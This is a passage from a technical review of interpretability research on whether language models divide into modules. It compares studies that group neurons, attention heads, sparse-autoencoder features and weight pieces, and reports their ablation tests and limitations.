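A group adds to this total only if its average link is stronger than γ. Whether two small groups merge depends on the links between them, not on the size of the whole graph, so the method avoids the forced merging that affects Q. Shilov and colleagues used six values of γ from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results and kept groups of up to 128 neurons. They set aside 17 "always on" neurons that reached the top five on more than a fifth of the prompts.

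They tested the groups on another ten million prompts by setting neurons to zero at the last token and measuring the KL divergence between the original and changed predictions. Halving the probability of every plausible next token would give a divergence of about 0.7. For a given set of layers, a group passes on a prompt if it meets all three of these conditions:

| MLP neurons removed in those layers | Required KL divergence | What this establishes |
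|---|---|---|
| The group | At least 0.7 | The group is necessary |
| All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 | The layers matter on this prompt |
| All except the group and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 | The group is sufficient within these layers |

Without the check on the layers, a group could seem sufficient merely because the prediction didn't depend on those layers.

### Six neurons after "an"

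One of the groups makes the model continue with a vowel after "an". Its core is six neurons, each in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14. The full group passed on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an".

To test whether the group matters for "an" in general, the researchers sampled 8,000 prompts ending in that word, whether or not the group had passed on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99. The probability of the model's original first choice, which averaged 0.57, changed by an average of 0.42. After "Diagnostic services play an", for example, the model's next word changed from "essential" to "crucial". Removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping only the group's six neurons and four always-on ones, and removing the other 86,000 or so in the same layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

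Removing everything in the six layers except the six always-on neurons caused a median damage of 3.15, less than removing those six neurons alone. The other neurons in these layers therefore seem to make the prediction worse when the six are missing, although they have little effect when the six are present.

The researchers also tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the group passes. In every test, they removed all the other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones.

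| Members of the group kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 4.56 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All six | 0.06 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect on its own, but removing any single member, including this neuron, changes almost nothing. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting.

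Another group has seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 and copies names from earlier in the prompt. In a text about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", removing the group changes the prediction from "Delta" to "location" where the name should recur. Removing one critical neuron in this group raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Groups that pass the same tests can therefore be organised very differently inside.

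### One prompt in ten

At least one group passed for at least one layer on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. This share fell to 8.7% when a single group had to pass for four layers at once, and to 3.3% for twelve. With groups limited to 16 neurons, the share for at least one layer was still 6.7%.

Some of this coverage doesn't depend on grouping the right neurons together. In a separate run with one million prompts, the real groups covered 9.94% of prompts and shuffled groups covered 2.91%. Shuffling swapped neurons between groups within each layer, so every group kept its size and its layers. Some shuffled groups probably passed because a single powerful neuron can account for one layer. The comparison used only the one-layer standard, so it gives no chance level for the twelve-layer figure, although the twelve-layer standard is presumably much harder for a shuffled group to meet.

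Most of the groups do simple jobs. Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify 5,281 of them. About 42% complete common phrases such as "each other", and another 20% lower the probability of particular words. Only 4% retrieve information or calculate. Grammar groups make up 3% of the total but account for 15% of the prompts the classified groups cover.

A group can pass the sufficiency test without being a closed module. To isolate the "an" group, the researchers removed neurons from only six of the model's 32 MLPs, and only at the last token. The other 26 MLPs, all 1,024 attention heads and everything at earlier tokens worked normally. They presumably supply the meaning of the sentence, which the model needs to choose "essential" over "orange". A closed module would also have few connections to the rest of the model, and these tests don't measure connections. The six neurons could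 read from thousands of features and affect thousands more without changing the test results.

The prompts that no group covers aren't evidence of diffuse computation either. The search considers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it misses mechanisms that work through attention heads or across several tokens. For each value of γ, it puts every neuron in exactly one group, which can split groups that share neurons. Rare behaviours may not appear often enough to create links. A prompt also counts only if removing almost all the MLP neurons in some set of layers substantially changes the prediction, which excludes behaviours for which components elsewhere can compensate well.

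Shilov and colleagues suggest that a model might concentrate only some behaviours in a few neurons because reserving neurons for one job uses up capacity. This may be worthwhile only for frequent computations that need precise answers, such as closing a bracket. They haven't tested this idea, and frequent behaviours are also easier for their method to find.

### Attention heads grouped by their weights

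*The Communication Map of a Transformer* builds its graph from the model's weights, without running the model on any text. An earlier head can affect a later one by changing what it looks for, what it matches against or what information it passes on. Counting each of these separately gives 28,512 possible channels between heads in GPT-2 small. Richard Zhe Wang compared each channel's coupling with that of other channels of the same type spanning the same number of layers, then kept the 1,051 that stood out.

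Of the model's 144 heads, 133 form one connected graph, which divides into five groups of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. Each group spans at least eight of the 12 layers, so the groups aren't just blocks of neighbouring layers. But the division's modularity (Q) of 0.283 is no better than chance, so evidence that a group is real has to come from ablation.

Wang ablated only the group of 30, because its function was known in advance. It contains all five of the heads that most clearly copy repeated text. To measure copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 again and calculated

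copying gain = (average loss on the first block) − (average loss on the repeat)

Random tokens are unpredictable until they repeat, so the intact model has a large gain of 12.4 nats. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of that gain. Doing the same to five random sets of 30 heads, with the same number in each layer, removed a median of 1.9% and at most 4.9%.

These controls are weaker than they look because the five copying heads alone account for 60.8% of the gain, so any group containing them would have seemed important. Removing the other 25 heads is a better test of the group's boundary, and it reduced the gain by 72.9%, compared with at most 3.5% for matched random sets.

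One of those 25 is a head in layer 4 that attends to the previous token and is strongly coupled to the copying heads. Removing it alone caused a loss of only 1.9%. Removing only the other 24 caused a loss of 13.5%, within the range for the random sets, one of which caused a loss of 36.1%. The loss from removing all 25 together is nearly five times the sum of the losses from removing the layer 4 head and the other 24 separately, so the 24 probably include backups for the layer 4 head. This is good evidence that the weights can be used to find group members that tests on single heads would miss.

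Wang repeated the experiment in five more models:

| Model | Heads in the group | Copying lost | Random heads, matched by layer | Random heads, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
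| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

(The loss exceeds 100% when the model does worse on the repeat than on the first block. The GPT-2 small controls differ slightly from those above because Wang drew new random sets.)

The result is clear in the two smaller GPT-2 models. In GPT-Neo, random heads matched by layer did almost as much damage as the group, so the experiment provides little evidence about that group in particular. In Pythia-2.8B, many layers had too few other heads to build a separate control, so about half of the layer-matched control came from the group itself. The control that ignored layers avoided this overlap and did only 2.9% damage. But the Pythia group contains 43% of the model's heads, which makes it much larger than the small modules circuit researchers hope to find.

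The copying heads also depend on units outside the group. Wang ranked the neurons in GPT-2 small by how strongly their weights feed the five copying heads. Removing the top 100 reduced the copying gain by less than 1%, but removing the top 1,000, which is 2.7% of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5%. Removing matched random sets of 1,000 reduced it by a median of 0.1%. This part of the computation fits the diffuse view, since it involves hundreds of neurons that each make a small difference.

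A large loss of copying can't establish that a group of heads is a module, because a channel shared by the whole model can be as necessary as a specialised group. In another of Wang's experiments, deleting just two directions from the residual stream of GPT-2 small removed 92.3% of the gain. Heads throughout the model read and write along these directions, and deleting the directions raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, compared with 0.51 for deleting the group of 30 heads. Wang did not test whether the 30 heads could copy without the other 114, or what the remaining four groups do.

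### Attention heads grouped by their activity

In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li and colleagues grouped attention heads by activity, measured as the size of each head's output on each token. All heads read from the residual stream, so their activity tends to rise and fall with the stream's size. Li and colleagues subtracted this shared variation before correlating the heads.

In GPT-2 small, the best division had a Q of 0.176, compared with 0.008 for a model of the same shape with random weights. The groups therefore come from training. But training also makes activity correlated in ways unrelated to modules, so beating random weights is a weak test. Li and colleagues describe a stricter comparison, with random graphs in which each head keeps the same number of connections, but don't report a Q for it.

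The groups partly match the IOI circuit, whose discoverers assigned 26 heads to seven roles. About 81% of these heads were in the same group as most of the heads with their role. The figure was 70% in the model with random weights, and 66% when the researchers shuffled the roles among the 26 heads. These baselines are high because some roles have only two or three heads, which can easily end up in the same group by chance.

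In Llama-3.1-8B, sets of four heads share some of their weights by design. On average, 79.5% of each set fell in the same group, compared with 68.5% when the researchers shuffled the heads within each layer. Heads that share weights receive very similar information, so this shows that the method detects common inputs, but heads with common inputs may have different functions. Li and colleagues ran no ablations and present their groups as hypotheses for later causal tests.

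Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, ran such tests on three models with about a billion active parameters each. Xu measured how strongly each head focuses on a single token and counted the head as "on" when its focus was above its own median. A statistical model then predicted each head's state from the states of all the others. Two heads are strongly linked only if they remain related after accounting for the other heads, which removes some indirect correlations. Xu used existing labels for the heads to decide how many groups to form and which group to ablate, so this search also used information about function.

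In the model OLMo 1B, Xu found a group of ten heads in the first two layers. Removing this group raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.44 nats and cut accuracy from 28% to 10%, whereas removing each of five random sets of ten heads slightly lowered the loss. By default, Xu's random sets can include heads from any layer. Heads in the first layers may matter more in general than those in later ones, so a fairer control would have used other heads from the same two layers.

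In Pythia 1B, removing a group of nine heads cut accuracy from 28% to 21% but raised the loss by only 0.05 nats. The other two tests in ordinary models used artificial repeated text, and their controls did come from the same layers as the groups. Removing one group of five heads did about as much damage as removing all 16 heads in its layer, but the model predicted only 1% of the tokens correctly before the removal, so it had little accuracy to lose. The other group, with 25 heads across seven layers, was only moderately more important than random sets of heads.

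The third model, OLMoE, is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of many alternative MLPs. Xu found no groups in it on ordinary text until sorting the texts by which experts processed them. One set of texts then yielded groups that matched the existing labels about three standard deviations better than groups from randomly sorted texts. But removing the best candidate, a group of 22 related heads, improved the model's predictions, lowering the loss by 0.65 nats on the texts that had produced the group and by 1.25 nats on the others. Removing random sets of heads lowered the loss much less.

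The groups also changed with the text used to find them. Within the same model, the agreement between groups found with artificial text and groups found with ordinary text was between 0 and 0.15, where 1 means identical and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A group that is part of the model's structure should reappear when the text changes.

Nam et al., in *Causal Head Gating*, also question whether heads belong to fixed modules. In Llama 3 models, they found several small sets of heads that were each sufficient for the same task, and a head's role depended on which other heads were present. They call this low modularity, but they are referring to single heads. A group of heads could still be a module if the heads that affect one another's roles are all inside it.

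### Features grouped by their activity

Deng and colleagues grouped SAE features in Gemma 2 2B by correlating their activity from one layer to the next. They chose their tasks first, so the search was only partly automatic. Each task combined a concept with a relation, as in asking for the capital of China. For each prompt, they took the five most active features at each token in each layer, grouped them, and ablated each group to measure how much the prediction changed. Two or three groups per prompt usually had much larger effects than the rest.

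For questions about countries, one of these groups represented the country and another the relation. When the researchers removed the China group from a question about its capital, the most likely answers became Madrid, Warsaw and Rome. When they removed the group for capitals, "China" became one of the most likely answers. The China groups from questions about the capital and the currency were identical. Country groups mostly began in the first layer, while relation groups were concentrated in later ones.

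The researchers then tried to change the model's answers by removing one group and activating another. When they replaced the China group with the Nigeria group, for instance, the model named English as China's language. These tests used a different prompt format from the one used to find the groups.

| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
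| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The groups worked better than single features. Using only the most influential feature for each country or relation lowered the success rates for countries to 83%, 83% and 75%. The country groups were specific. Removing them left accuracy at 100% on questions about other countries and relations and on the verb tasks, and at 93% on translation. The verb groups were much less specific. Removing them lowered accuracy to 63–73% on all three tasks.

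This is good evidence that a model can store a country and a relation in separate sets of features, but the way the groups form makes them weaker evidence for modules. The country appears only once in each prompt. If two features are active on that token and nowhere else in the prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, whatever they represent. The method can therefore group all the features that respond only to that token. This might explain why some groups for the word "beautiful" included features about Scotland.

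The links between layers are also ambiguous. These SAEs describe the residual stream, which carries information forward unchanged unless a later component alters it, so a China feature in layer 5 and another in layer 6 may describe the same signal, with no computation between them.

The features that Deng and colleagues dropped for firing on more than 1% of tokens are likely to be hubs. If ten separate pairs of features all connect to one hub, they form a single group, and deleting the hub leaves ten groups. When the researchers ablated the frequent features in preliminary experiments, the model's output became incoherent. The output evidently depends on these features, so the country groups may be less separate than they appear in the graph. The researchers also chose the final groups by hand, partly by checking which ablations changed the answers in a suitable way.

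Earlier research examined how features' directions relate to which features are active together. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2025, first released in 2024), Li, Michaud and colleagues ran 50,000 documents through Gemma 2 2B. They recorded which of about 16,000 features in layer 12 were active in each 256-token passage and grouped the features that tended to appear in the same passages. When they divided the features into two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three groups, the prose group split into one for dialogue and short messages and one for long scientific papers.

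The grouping used no information about direction, yet features in the same group tended to point in similar directions. A simple classifier predicted a feature's group from its direction with an accuracy 74 standard deviations above that for random directions. Agreement between these groups and groups based only on direction was 954 standard deviations above chance. These figures rule out coincidence but don't measure how strong the pattern is, because with 16,000 features even a slight tendency can be many standard deviations above chance.

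The finding is evidence against the simplest version of superposition, but it is weaker evidence for modules, because all the features come from one layer and can't connect to one another. If every code feature includes a small component that means "this is code", the features will have similar directions even if they have unrelated functions. An SAE that splits one feature into several similar ones would also produce similar directions.

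### Joint activity and connections

| Study | Units | What links them | Comparison with chance | Causal test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B | Importance on the same prompts | Neurons shuffled between groups | Necessity, and sufficiency within chosen layers | Groups pass for at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts |
| *The Communication Map of a Transformer* | Heads in GPT-2 small | Strong coupling between weights | Random heads for the ablation, no random graphs for Q | Ablation of one group | 94.7% of copying lost |
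| Li and colleagues | Heads in GPT-2 small and other models | Correlated output size | Random weights and shuffled labels | None | Q of 0.176, against 0.008 with random weights |
| Xu | Heads in three models | Related changes in focus | Random heads | Ablation of one group per test | Removal did harm in four tests and helped in one |
| Deng and colleagues | SAE features in Gemma 2 2B | Correlated activity in adjacent layers | None for the groups | Ablation and replacement | Replacing a country changed the answer as predicted in 96% of cases |
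| Li, Michaud and colleagues | SAE features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B | Activity in the same passages | Shuffled groups and random directions | None | Features active together have similar directions |

Four of these graphs link units that are active together, even if they aren't connected. Suppose a feature for French text activates ten later features. All 11 are active on the same texts, so the co-activation graph contains 55 links, but only ten are real connections. Real connections can also be missing from the graph, such as when one feature suppresses another. A feature with constant activity can't correlate with anything, so its connections are missing even if all 11 features depend on it.

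Li and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.03) between the wiring between pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and how closely their activity matched. The correlation rose only to 0.20 when they compared heads within the middle or the late layers.

Neurons, too, can be active together without doing a job together. In their run with one million prompts, Shilov and colleagues also selected neurons by activation alone, ignoring their effect on the output. These groups covered between 2.5% and 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the 2.9% for shuffled versions of their original groups and far below the 9.9% for the originals.

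Joint importance is therefore a much better guide than joint activity, but it doesn't establish a connection either. The six "an" neurons could each detect the article independently and promote the same words, and the graph would link them just as strongly. The ablations support this interpretation, because the group still works when any single neuron is removed. If the neurons passed a signal from one to the next, removing one from the middle would interrupt it. The six are probably a role group spread over several layers.

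The copying group might be a chain, since its critical neuron is in the earliest of its layers, but it would look the same if that neuron simply had the largest effect. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to measure the weights between members and the weights that cross the group's boundary, then ablate the same group. None of the six studies reports both the weight measurements and the ablation for any group.

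## Whether neurons, parameters or sparse training give cleaner parts

The searches for groups of neurons, attention heads and SAE features all took their units as given. With the wrong units, even a modular model can produce a graph without clear modules. Some researchers believe this has happened with SAE features. In their view, language models do divide into parts, but a dictionary trained on activations finds the wrong ones. The main alternatives are to use neurons as the units, to split up the weights instead of the activations, or to train new models whose parts are easier to see.

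### Animals and their attributes

A sparse dictionary can't include both "animal" and "elephant" without counting their shared part twice. A thought experiment shows why this matters for modules. Suppose a model represents 1,000 animals in a subspace of 50 dimensions, where each dimension stands for an attribute such as size or furriness. "Elephant" is then one combination of attribute values. Some circuits read the elephant direction, for example to look up facts about elephants. Others read the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies.

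The model's activity in this subspace can be described completely as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes. A dictionary that used both at full strength would reconstruct twice the true activity. Halving every activation corrects the total but makes the graph worse. The table leaves out small accidental overlaps between animals.

| Dictionary | Connections into a circuit for elephant facts | Connections into a circuit that reads size |
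|---|---|---|
| Animals only | 1 | 1,000 |
| Attributes only | 50 | 1 |
| Both, at half strength | 51 | 1,001 |

Each circuit reads a single direction, yet every dictionary makes at least one of them look diffuse.

Critics of the example reply that this model has no real concept of an elephant, only of its attributes. A model would need a separate label direction for each animal to tell a small, pink, furry elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. A dictionary could then include both labels and attributes without counting anything twice. Defenders answer that the elephant direction is still special because some circuits read it, which a graph of attributes doesn't show. The example is hypothetical, so its importance depends on how often circuits in real models read the same activity in different ways.

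### Features of the activations

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues more generally that a dictionary trained on one layer's activations finds features that explain the statistics of those activations. These may differ from the features the model uses in its computations. Suppose a model represents shapes that are red or blue and square or round. An SAE could learn four combined features, such as "red square", with one active per shape, or it could learn colour and shape separately, with two active. The sparsity penalty favours the combined features, even if later layers read colour and shape separately. A graph of combined features would then connect every node to both the colour circuit and the shape circuit, so the two would not appear as separate modules.

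In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one reader objected that adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" gives the same result as measuring the effect of "red". The researchers accept that their argument isn't conclusive, but they point out that neurons also contain all the information in a layer, and the purpose of a dictionary was to save people from having to piece that information together.

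The size of the dictionary can distort the units too. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show that large SAEs split general features into specific ones unreliably. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe the opposite error, in which an SAE with fewer features than the model merges parts of correlated features. They think nearly all SAEs for language models are too narrow in this sense. A merged feature would have the connections of everything it combines, which could join separate groups.

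Transcoders can also get the steps of a computation wrong. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting, where many algorithms give the same result. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows one such error in a toy model that computes Boolean logic. The transcoder replaced a chain of steps with a sum of single-step circuits. This can also make a graph denser, because removing one intermediate feature can require many direct connections in its place.

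### Neurons inside the MLP

Neurons require no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. They seemed unsuitable in earlier work on subject-verb agreement, because circuits of neurons had to be many times larger than circuits of SAE features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference to two choices of method.

Earlier comparisons used the MLP's output, where each number is a weighted sum over thousands of neurons. Arora and colleagues instead measured each neuron directly after its nonlinear function, before this mixing, which made the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons. Nothing comparable encourages features to align with individual numbers in the output.

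The second choice is how to score a neuron. The earlier method averages gradients over several steps, which is slow and can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues used RelP, which makes the model linear for a given input by holding fixed the normalisation scale, the attention pattern of each head and the gate that controls each neuron. A single backward pass then gives every neuron's contribution. They tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

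With both changes, about 200 neurons out of roughly 460,000 gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness across the four types of agreement sentence, and around 100 were enough to control the choice of verb. These circuits were about as small as circuits of SAE features. Neurons also gave much smaller circuits than the alternatives when the method used only the original sentences, without matched singular and plural pairs.

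Arora and colleagues also repeated the experiment that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, using the chat version of the same model. Their method selected 257 neurons. They chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of five of the six groups changed the model's answer in the expected way. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

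The circuits contain few neurons but many connections. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%. That is at least a tenth of all possible pairs, so if the neurons were divided into equal groups with no connections between them, there could be at most about ten groups. A small set of neurons that connect densely to one another could still be a module, but the experiment didn't measure their connections to the rest of the model.

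The main objection to this approach is that neurons can be polysemantic. A neuron that responds to citations, dialogue and Korean text would belong to several unrelated circuits, which a test on one task can't reveal. Even in the Dallas circuit, one neuron that promotes "Austin" is described as "words ending in 'un'", and one in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. But Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons, so polysemantic neurons may be a smaller problem for circuits than their descriptions suggest, at least among the neurons that matter most on average. Goodfire's search for groups of neurons also found many small groups with recognisable, mostly simple functions.

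### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides a model's weights into pieces and then asks which pieces each input needs. For a weight matrix W, the division is

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece reads activity along a direction v and writes along a direction u, and Δ is whatever the pieces leave out. In the animal example, one piece could read "elephant" and another "size". This doesn't count anything twice, because the pieces have to add up to the weights, but the directions they read don't have to add up to a single description of the activations.

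Training aims for four properties. The pieces should add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be necessary on any input, the unnecessary ones should be removable without changing the output, and each piece should be simple. A separate network predicts the importance gᵢ of each piece at each token, from 0 to 1. The model then runs with every piece multiplied by a number mᵢ, where

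gᵢ ≤ mᵢ ≤ 1

A piece with an importance of 1 must stay at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from zero to full. Training penalises both importance and any change in the model's output.

Letting the unimportant pieces take any combination of strengths is a much stricter test than removing them all together. For example, if two pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the prediction. The stricter test also prevents a decomposition from having a separate piece for every training example, because those pieces would interfere with one another when switched on together.

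The first version of the method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, stored each component as a full set of weights, so each took up as much memory as the whole model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the smaller pieces described above and chooses the strengths mᵢ at random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversary that searches for the strengths that damage the output most.

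They also add a penalty on how often each piece is important, because a piece can have the simple form uvᵀ and still combine unrelated jobs. In one theoretical network, eight separate circuits share the same starting neurons or the same destination neurons, so their weights add up to a single piece. The penalty favors separating these circuits.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were in use, and an average token needed 205. With every piece switched on, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important pieces, it was 2.94, about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The pieces were roughly as easy to interpret as transcoder features. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times 38,912,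 the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, so parameter decomposition seems to avoid feature splitting.

The pieces also show why attention heads can be poor units. One query piece and one key piece together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads of the same layer. Removing that query piece greatly reduced this attention, while removing other query pieces had little effect. A graph with heads as nodes would split this one operation across several nodes.

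Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, extend parameter decomposition to Qwen-3-8B, a model more than 100 times larger. The same weights can be split in many ways, and they narrow the choice by linking each piece of the weights to the activation features it reads or writes. They use the method to recover mechanisms behind the circuit for choosing the right name. But the pieces then depend partly on a decomposition of the activations, which defenders of the wrong-units position distrust.

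### Six pieces or 150

The adversary greatly affects the apparent size of a circuit. Given "The princess lost", the 67-million-parameter model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the smallest set of pieces that preserved this prediction. With all the other pieces removed, six were enough. When the prediction also had to survive random and adversarial changes to the other pieces, the set grew to 150. The table gives the probability of "her" for each set.

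| Pieces outside the set | Set of six | Set of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Strengths chosen at random | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Strengths chosen by the adversary | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

In the small set, one path carries the information that a princess is female, and another encodes that a pronoun is likely to follow "lost". These paths make the set look like a convincing circuit, but its six pieces don't suppress other paths that would lead to different words. The high probabilities are also a warning sign, like faithfulness scores above 100%.

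A second example shows how a standard ablation can mislead. To close the angle bracket in "< u , v", the model uses attention in several layers. In the full model, removing the pieces that write results from the first of these layers to the last token lowered the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015. When only the circuit's pieces were running, removing the same pieces left the probability at almost 1, so they would have seemed unnecessary in a test of the isolated circuit.

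An average token needs 205 pieces for everything the model does with it, so the three tokens of "The princess lost" need about 600. Predicting the one pronoun takes about 150, which is far less compact than six pieces suggest. That count could be too high, because an adversarial search can add up tiny, accidental effects from pieces that hardly matter in normal use, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how strict the test should be. It could also be too low, because the search can still do damage. Across ordinary text, changing supposedly unimportant pieces gave a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160.

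### Whether the pieces form modules

Bushnaq and colleagues call a network modular if it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. Their results support calling the small model modular in this sense, since processing each token requires only about 2% of the pieces. But this sparse activity doesn't establish that any group of pieces has a sparse boundary.

The bracket circuit comes closer to a module. Most of its 158 pieces appear to specialise in closing brackets and other delimiters. The circuits for "The princess lost" and "The prince lost", with 150 and 160 pieces respectively, shared 95 pieces at the same positions, and the pieces that represent femaleness appeared only in the princess circuit. We would expect much of this overlap because the two sentences are nearly identical. To test for a boundary between circuits, a researcher would also need to compare unrelated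 predictions and measure the connections that leave each circuit.

The method has a step that groups the pieces into larger components spanning several matrices. One responds to left angle brackets and includes pieces from two attention layers. But the researchers rarely used this step and did not tune it carefully. It groups pieces that are important at the same token, so it has the same weakness as the co-activation graphs of neurons and features. It also can't join pieces that do one job across several tokens, as pieces in attention layers often do.

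Editing a piece of the model also tests how separate it is. Several pieces were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon such as ":)". Bushnaq and colleagues changed one piece's write direction so that the model would predict "o", turning the emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, but it also affected other text. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked, with fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on ten examples did better on nearby tokens but worse on text in general. The researchers chose emoticons because the relevant pieces looked unusually specialised, so the result is weak evidence about how easily other behaviours could be isolated.

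### Training with few weights

OpenAI's researchers avoid decomposition by training models to have few connections. In the sparsest models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Training starts with all the weights and gradually lowers the number that can be nonzero. A milder constraint leaves about a quarter of activations nonzero.

To measure the circuits, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in Python code, each with two possible answers. For each task, they trained a set of on/off switches to remove as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss below 0.15. A node is a very small unit, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and removed nodes stay fixed at their average activity. By this measure, the sparse model's circuits were 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Removing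 only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

One circuit with 12 nodes and nine connections determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another indicates which kind it is. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 could serve other tasks, so the circuit is small but not isolated. A researcher can still inspect all 41, whereas a typical feature in a dense model has too many connections to inspect.

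Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, which is good evidence that it uses the mechanism found in the circuit.

In sparse training, removing more weights from a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models can have both smaller circuits and better predictions, but the researchers have not kept circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

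### A circuit for a nonsense task

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, replicated the main result on simple stories instead of code. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then used the same pruning method to find a circuit for a task the model doesn't do, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Pruning can therefore produce a small, accurate circuit that the model itself doesn't use.

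Some nodes also changed their role after pruning. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but not in the original. In another circuit, the original attention head attended to a person's name earlier in the text, while the pruned version attended equally to every token. The pruned version still worked because the remaining nodes were active almost only on names.

Circuits could also fail where the full model succeeded. In one task, the model was given text about two people and had to predict "him" or "her" for the first. Drori pruned the model using only opposite-gender pairs, where a circuit can also get the right pronoun by predicting the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model gave the right pronoun a probability of 0.89 on these pairs and 0.81 on same-gender pairs. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss. But many of those circuits gave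 the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender pairs, because they were predicting the opposite of the second person's gender, which the full model wasn't doing.

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training is a mistake. Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas OpenAI's researchers replaced them with averages. Zeroing gave smaller circuits, but Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. Normalisation contributes to the problem by magnifying the weak signal left after most nodes are removed. Preventing this made the circuits much larger but improved their performance on new pairs in only one of two models.

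One researcher who works on parameter decomposition suspects that neuron circuits have the same flaw, but has not checked. They may have less of it, because Arora and colleagues rank neurons by their contribution to the original model's output and keep the highest, whereas the pruning method searches directly for any set of nodes that gives the right answer. Neither method tests the circuit against an adversary, so both could miss components that normally oppose one another.

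### Building boundaries into a model

Unlike sparse weights, a mixture-of-experts model partly specifies which parts should be separate, because each expert has its own weights. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, studied this in toy networks that had to compress and recover a list of features. They compared a dense network with six hidden dimensions to one with three experts of two dimensions each. Any two features could interfere in the dense network, but in the mixture of experts, interference occurred only between some features within the same expert.

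Superposition decreased as the number of experts grew, with total parameters held equal, but the dense network represented more features and usually reconstructed them more accurately. These networks have a single layer, so their experts never exchange information. In a language model, every expert reads from and writes to the same residual stream, where features from different experts can overlap again. Separate weights also don't guarantee separate functions, as Béna and Goodman found in a network with two halves.

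### What a clean division would show

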